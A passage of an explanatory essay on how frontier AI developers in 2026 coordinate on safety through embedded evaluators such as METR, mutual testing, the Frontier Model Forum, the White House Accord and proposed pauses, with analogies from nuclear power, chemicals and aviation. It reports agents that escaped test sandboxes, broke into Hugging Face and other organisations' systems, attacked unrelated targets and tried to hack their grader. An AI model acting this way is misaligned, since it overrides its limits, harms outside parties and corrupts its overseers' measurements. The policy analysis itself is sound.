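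Suppose Anthropic had agreed with its rivals to slow down and promised not to exceed 1.6 times its old rate. METR's best estimate would suggest a breach, but Anthropic could cite the confidence interval to deny it. Evaluators could more easily check a promise about dates or computing power. METR's data included the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders do not normally learn. Regular reports of that date would shorten the time a company could race before its rivals found out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay makes cheating worthwhile.

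METR also found that Anthropic's public account was less informative than its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by calling the speed-up roughly twofold.

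One of Anthropic's safety thresholds applies at a twofold speed-up, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She noted that Anthropic had written in a stock market filing a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

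So a rival learned something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. But it could not check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than it has under the terms it announced in October. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing parts include an analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

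Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The redactions may have kept competitors from copying Anthropic's methods, but they didn't hide that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which was the news most likely to alarm a competitor.

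### When rivals test each other

Companies can also check each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. OpenAI's report calls the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. The companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests could measure the models' underlying behaviour.

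OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, its leading model at the time, but that GPT-4o was more willing to help with misuse.

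Anthropic had no commercial reason to report that a competitor's product behaved better than its own, so these results are more believable than praise from the company that made the model. Each company also learned from the other's choice of tests. Anthropic wrote in its published findings, quoted by VentureBeat, that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

But the exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not show how long either company had tested them before release, whether it had kept its promises or what it was using internally. Rivals are also badly placed to investigate those questions, because the necessary access would reveal the work they compete on. An evaluator with no model of its own to sell can investigate further. In mutual testing, each company might also go easy on its rival in the hope of the same treatment.

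### Dependence, sanctions and secrecy

Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too, because they need the goodwill of the companies they examine. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and not truly independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

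Pay can also weaken evaluators' independence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, he argues, their pay will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

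METR (2026) wrote in a May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. On October 20, METR published another critical review, saying that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have blocked that review under its older terms, but it removed nothing.

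METR agreed in May, October and November that the current risk was low, and none of its reviews required Anthropic to withdraw a model or give up revenue. The arrangement will face a harder test when an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use. Anthropic has said that it wants several teams with access like METR's, which would make it harder to silence criticism by dropping one of them. It also thinks that a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay for the evaluations. For now, it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work and is discussing with METR whether METR could fund some of the embedded work itself.

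Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it, and listen to them because of the threat of heavy fines. Bank supervisors can order changes without publishing anything. METR has no such power over Anthropic, though it can publish its findings.

In a stag hunt, a believable report may be enough without such powers, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would help only if customers, courts or regulators used it to reward caution or punish carelessness. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A legal right of access would prevent the company from removing evaluators who criticize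 it, though Karpf's worries about pay and careers would remain.

Secrecy is hard to fix because the information that would build trust can also speed up a rival. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. Published evidence would also help outside scientists distinguish rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra adds that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, so evaluators should first produce better evidence about what the companies are doing.

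A company might accept an evaluator's verdict on a rival without seeing the evidence if the evaluator had examined both companies by the same method. METR is well placed to do this because it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a similar exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR's current terms make a fair comparison harder, because it can look broadly at risks inside Anthropic but its work at OpenAI starts with a single training run.

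## Industry bodies, talks with governments and shared incident reports

Even with equal access to Anthropic and OpenAI, METR could compare the two companies fairly only if they agreed on what counts as a failed test. Rivals can settle such questions one contract at a time, or together through an industry body. Meeting regularly through such a body can also help them trust each other more.

Splitting their dealings into smaller exchanges can help developers keep cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms considers, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, deal with each other only when they release a model, and each sees a 40 percent chance of another release worth cooperating on. Each does better by betraying the other. If they instead split their dealings into six smaller exchanges per release,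 the chance of another exchange is about 86 percent each time, and cooperation can last. This works only for dealings the companies can split up, such as reports after each stage of testing, and not for a single release that could win the whole market.

Common definitions make false accusations less likely, and the benefit adds up over time. Suppose Alder has a 10 percent chance each month of wrongly thinking Birch has broken their agreement. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is then 72 percent. If Alder responds to any apparent breach by rushing from then on, two honest companies will probably end up in a race. A clearer definition of a full test that cuts the monthly chance to 1 percent lowers the yearly chance to 11 percent. A place to raise complaints can also help. If talking it over clears up four out of five false alarms, the yearly chance of an unresolved one is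 22 percent instead of 72, even if the definition stays vague.

Contact between companies also gives them early warning of faults. A company that hears about a rival's near miss can check its own systems for the same fault, which is useful even if it does not trust the rival to be careful.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed these six companies as its members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The list did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

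In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules)
- threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

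Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' lawyers, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security weaknesses. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of what they find or only what they lose little by sharing.

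The agreement is voluntary, so the Forum can't make a member disclose anything, and nothing in the three categories commits a member to test for longer or postpone a release. Any penalty for withholding information is unknown because, as *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, the full agreement is not public. The same commentary suggests that a private channel could still be valuable for safety research, since a company's lawyers and press office may approve sharing a result with a few rivals even if they wouldn't let researchers publish it.

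Some information is safer to share this way than other information. Competitors learn little about how advanced a developer is from a new jailbreak it reports, and the jailbreak often works on their models too. A report of a dangerous new ability also reveals the developer's progress, and the Forum's channel sends it directly to competitors, unlike the confidential channel in Ding's model. A developer that fears setting off a faster race therefore has a reason not to report such an ability.

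The Forum's agreement is also poorly suited to accidents. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes companies sharing knowledge of risks with each other and informally briefing governments. It treats incident reporting as a separate channel, used after an accident and typically one-way, from a company to an authority. A company could report an escaped model to the other members as a case of dangerous autonomy, but the agreement's published categories do not clearly require it to.

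This gap became relevant in the summer of 2026, when three members disclosed similar accidents within a few weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Meta reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). With good early warning, the first company to notice the problem would have alerted the others before they repeated it. But a company may also have found an old incident only because a rival's disclosure made it search its records, in which case the warning worked, though late. The disclosure dates alone don't show whether companies repeated the problem for lack of a warning or found old incidents after a rival's disclosure.

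### A standards authority without a government

In September 2026, news emerged of a more ambitious plan by three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In an essay on September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing this before his essay. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

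On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the plan in detail. The authority would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and work out how developers should fulfill their existing promises. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that the center had enough resources.

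The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, which stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

The authority is modeled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to be members. No law would require AI developers to join the new authority, so a company that left or lost its membership could keep selling its models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier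 AI*, noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

Membership was also undecided. According to 李, the planners did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to join the first evaluations, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to newcomers, especially open-source developers who had no part in writing its rules. If the three founders set a testing standard that only rich companies can afford, they might make releases safer but also protect their own market.

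By December 5, there was no public sign that the authority had opened, though it was still within its own timetable. Companies signed other pledges in the meantime. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on December 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after two months of negotiation.

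### The White House Accord

The most prominent result of the September talks with the US government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with representatives of six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for the company that most reports called xAI. Nvidia's main role in the race is selling chips to the others. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign.

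Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
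- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release models, or sets a minimum testing time. A company could comply fully and still shorten its tests, as long as the auditors and the board committee were satisfied with its controls. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

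The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, whose report would give rivals little reason to trust the company.

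Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the recommended practices were already in place. They had not always worked. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to cut it off from the internet. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to company emails, the tests went ahead without proper security checks. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have learned of those concerns, but it would still have had to overrule executives who wanted faster testing.

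Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing the signatories would ever do. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race.

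One possible effect of the accord is OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators, though Altman had promised those before the signing.

### Two rivals with the same dangerous knowledge

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. The companies had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Both had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

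A joint approach makes sense here because secrecy works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it. If Anthropic alone had kept quiet, OpenAI could have published similar work and won the scientific credit. The companies also had more to gain from restraint, and less to lose, than when they compete for customers. Neither sells attacks on encryption, and both depend on it to protect their own models.

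The companies agreed to restrict publication and access but did not announce a pause in the research. Days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked the two companies to pause the research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Outsiders cannot check who inside either company can see the findings. A third developer might also discover the same weaknesses, so the agreement mainly gives whoever has to repair the affected systems more time.

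### Nuclear power: inspections with a price

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that another accident anywhere could close all of them, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using a team that includes staff from other companies' plants, and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The heads of the other companies see the ratings, but the public does not. A bad rating also raises the plant's premium at the insurer the companies jointly own.

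The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, reports that significant safety events per reactor fell from 2.38 in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The median plant's output also rose, from 62.7 percent of its potential in 1980 to almost 90 percent in 2000, so operators did not have to choose between safety and profit.

INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a case in which the two bodies needed each other. INPO had privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner had done little. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter,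 and the company's top managers soon left. Peer pressure had more effect once the regulator had shown it could stop the plant from earning money.

Even this combination missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick.

### Chemicals: a code without a penalty

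The chemical industry also responded to a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main association of US chemical manufacturers made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals, but they reported on their own progress and faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

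King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for the size of each plant and the type of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that membership had probably let careless companies appear responsible.

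A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more thoroughly for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care. It found that members' plants produced about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. But when the same economists studied accidents, they found that the programme had reduced them by about 69 percent, or three a year for every 100 plants.

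These results are compatible because an explosion kills a company's own workers and stops its production, while most of the damage from pollution falls on other people. A member therefore gains from good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody enforces the code. AI industry bodies may face the same division. Developers have good reasons to use a rival's advice on preventing jailbreaks or theft, but less reason to follow a voluntary code that protects the public but delays a release. In the mid-2000s, the association behind Responsible Care began to require independent certification.

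### Aviation: learning from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their mistakes, but few trusted an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

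In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for common causes of accidents and agrees on remedies. Its goal was to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80 percent within ten years, and the FAA calculated that the risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Since 2007, the airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders and crew reports through a system that lets them compare themselves with the industry average without seeing each other's records. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, no US passenger airline had another crash that killed many people for almost 16 years.

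As with nuclear power, other things changed too, including cockpit warning systems and training. That long record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came uncomfortably close near the airport. In 85 of these, they were less than about 460 metres apart horizontally and 60 metres vertically. The crash also shows the limits of collecting data, because the FAA had it but had not moved the helicopter route.

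### Comparing the AI bodies

The two more successful systems differed from Responsible Care in its early years mainly in having someone other than the company check its conduct and in making a bad result expensive.

| Body | Who takes part | Who checks | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US reactor operator | Teams from INPO and other plants | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, and a regulator that can shut the plant |
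| Responsible Care before certification | Members of the trade association | The members themselves | None stated |
| US aviation | All airlines are under the FAA, and most share data voluntarily | The FAA, helped by flight recorders and crew reports | Fines or loss of the right to fly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Nobody, as far as is public | None known |
| White House Accord | Six companies | An auditor of the company's choice | None stated |
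| Standards Authority (planned) | Three companies at first | Certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | Undecided |

We can estimate the penalty an AI body would need from the original prisoner's dilemma, where rushing gains Alder 1 point if Birch is careful and 2 if Birch rushes. If the penalty for rushing is less than 1, Alder still does better by rushing. At 1.5, the game becomes a stag hunt in which Alder should test fully if it is more than 50 percent sure that Birch will too. Above 2, full testing is the better choice whatever Birch does. If inspectors catch only half of all rushed releases, the penalties have to be twice as large. As far as anyone outside knows, the Frontier Model Forum imposes no penalty.

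The accord's auditors would be a step towards INPO if every signatory had to use the same standard and could see the others' results. Insurers, large customers or a regulator could then penalise a company for a bad audit. At present no signatory has to use a common standard, and the companies have less in common than reactor operators did in 1979. Most American utilities had a local monopoly at the time, so one could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers to it. Airlines do compete, but not on the techniques that keep a plane from hitting a mountain. AI developers compete on how well their models reason, act and follow instructions, and much of what makes a model safe also makes it a better product.

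Anonymous reporting is also harder to arrange for AI developers than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could be the source of a report about a swarm of agents that escaped from a frontier developer. California partly solves this problem by keeping incident reports confidential, and from 2027 the state must also publish an anonymized summary each year. That may help legislators, but a yearly summary is slow for an early warning, since the TWA crash came only six weeks after another airline's crew narrowly avoided the same accident.

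## Agreements to slow down together, and competition law

A warning from one developer prevents accidents elsewhere only if the others act on it. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed coordinated pausing, in which a failed test at one company would stop work at its rivals too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the steps:

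1. Frontier models go through tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose Alder is six weeks ahead of Birch when Alder's model fails a test, and the repairs take eight weeks. If Alder stops alone, it ends up two weeks behind. Alder keeps its lead if Birch also stops for those eight weeks, so it then has less reason to hide the result.

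Birch, however, loses eight weeks over a fault in another company's model, and it may insist that its own model is not similar. If Birch's model is still too weak to have the dangerous capability, Birch can fairly keep working until it catches up, and the companies will be evenly matched when the pause ends. In *Racing to the Precipice*, closely matched teams that know each other's capabilities take the greatest risks. A pause could therefore lead to a more dangerous race unless the companies use the time to make their models safer.

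Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to run the scheme. Each developer could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Developers could sign an agreement. They could all use the same auditor, who would test every model and trigger the pauses. Or a law could require them to test and pause.

A slowdown can also apply to different stages of a model's life:

| What the companies limit | What this prevents | What can continue |
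|---|---|---|
| Release | Harm by or to customers | Use inside the company, including work on the next model |
| Internal deployment | Accidents inside the company | Training of new models |
| Automated AI research | A new model speeding up work on its successor | Sales and all other uses |
| Training | More capable models | Use of existing models |

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they need inside access to tell whether it has started training one or is using one for research. The companies also need a rule for ending the slowdown. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A safety threshold avoids that, but companies can disagree about whether they have met it. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who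 adjudicates".

### How the idea reached company heads

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

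By June 2026, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On July 28, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. One signatory commented that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things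 worse.

The day after the statement came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The accident at Hugging Face made the danger more concrete. Amodei writes that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, but he does not treat the accident as OpenAI's failure alone, since Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe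 incidents.

By September 9, OpenAI was publicly calling for a slower race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported. Amodei published his essay three days later. Besides the Hugging Face accident, his reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed three steps:

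- Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and he promised that Anthropic would do it whether or not others did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

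He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend that time on alignment.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, expressed support for a slower pace in principle within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Parekh adds that Washington then called the idea a hoax. On September 15, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but stressed that this did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The companies still had to settle how much to slow down and who would hold them to it.

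### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his essay of November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe them:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Sensitive details go only to evaluators or regulators.
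- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block training and internal use as well as release, but has to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit keeps AI from improving itself without human involvement, a process called full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
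- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities.

The second principle fills a gap in Amodei's June essay, which did not make clear whether a company would need approval to use its own model.

He recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out. To estimate how much difference this makes, suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as the previous one. During a wait of W days, they keep using the old model and do work that would take W/s days with the new one. The wait therefore delays their work by W(1 − 1/s) days.

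| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

A 14-day wait delays research only slightly when each model is only slightly better at research than the last. The delay grows as each new model brings a larger speed-up, which is sensible for a limit on self-improvement, but it can never exceed 14 days. If a model could do a year's research in a week, the wait would help only if someone used the time to examine the model and had the power to extend the wait.

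Anthropic still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This exception reduces the limit's harm to safety, but it could also weaken the limit, since some safety research makes models more capable.

Anthropic has taken several other steps, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has also restricted access to the computers that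 hold its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

Amodei said no accident had prompted the training delay. He considers six weeks a long delay when the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An outside evaluator can check a start date or a 14-day ban on certain uses more easily than a promise to be careful, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell when it would have started training without its new policy.

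### OpenAI's ceilings

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common ceilings for their models and promise not to exceed them until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), reports that he wanted to base the ceilings on perplexity and other measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

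Developers can measure perplexity during training. If they all used the same secret sample of text, an evaluator could compare the results directly. This would leave less room for argument than METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. But perplexity can miss what a model learns later, because reinforcement learning can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. This may be why Pachocki also mentioned other measures.

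Pachocki warned that AI could begin to speed up its own development as early as 2027, but he did not say where the first ceiling should be or when it should take effect. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In their November 30 essay, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI (OpenAI).

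OpenAI also slowed down on its own in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI was responding to a known failure, whereas Anthropic presented its own delay as a precaution.

### When restraint becomes a cartel

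Competing companies may not simply agree to sell less or to release products later, because customers usually suffer. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between companies by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some as illegal per se, without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices and, ordinarily, to limit output, which a joint pause could appear to do.

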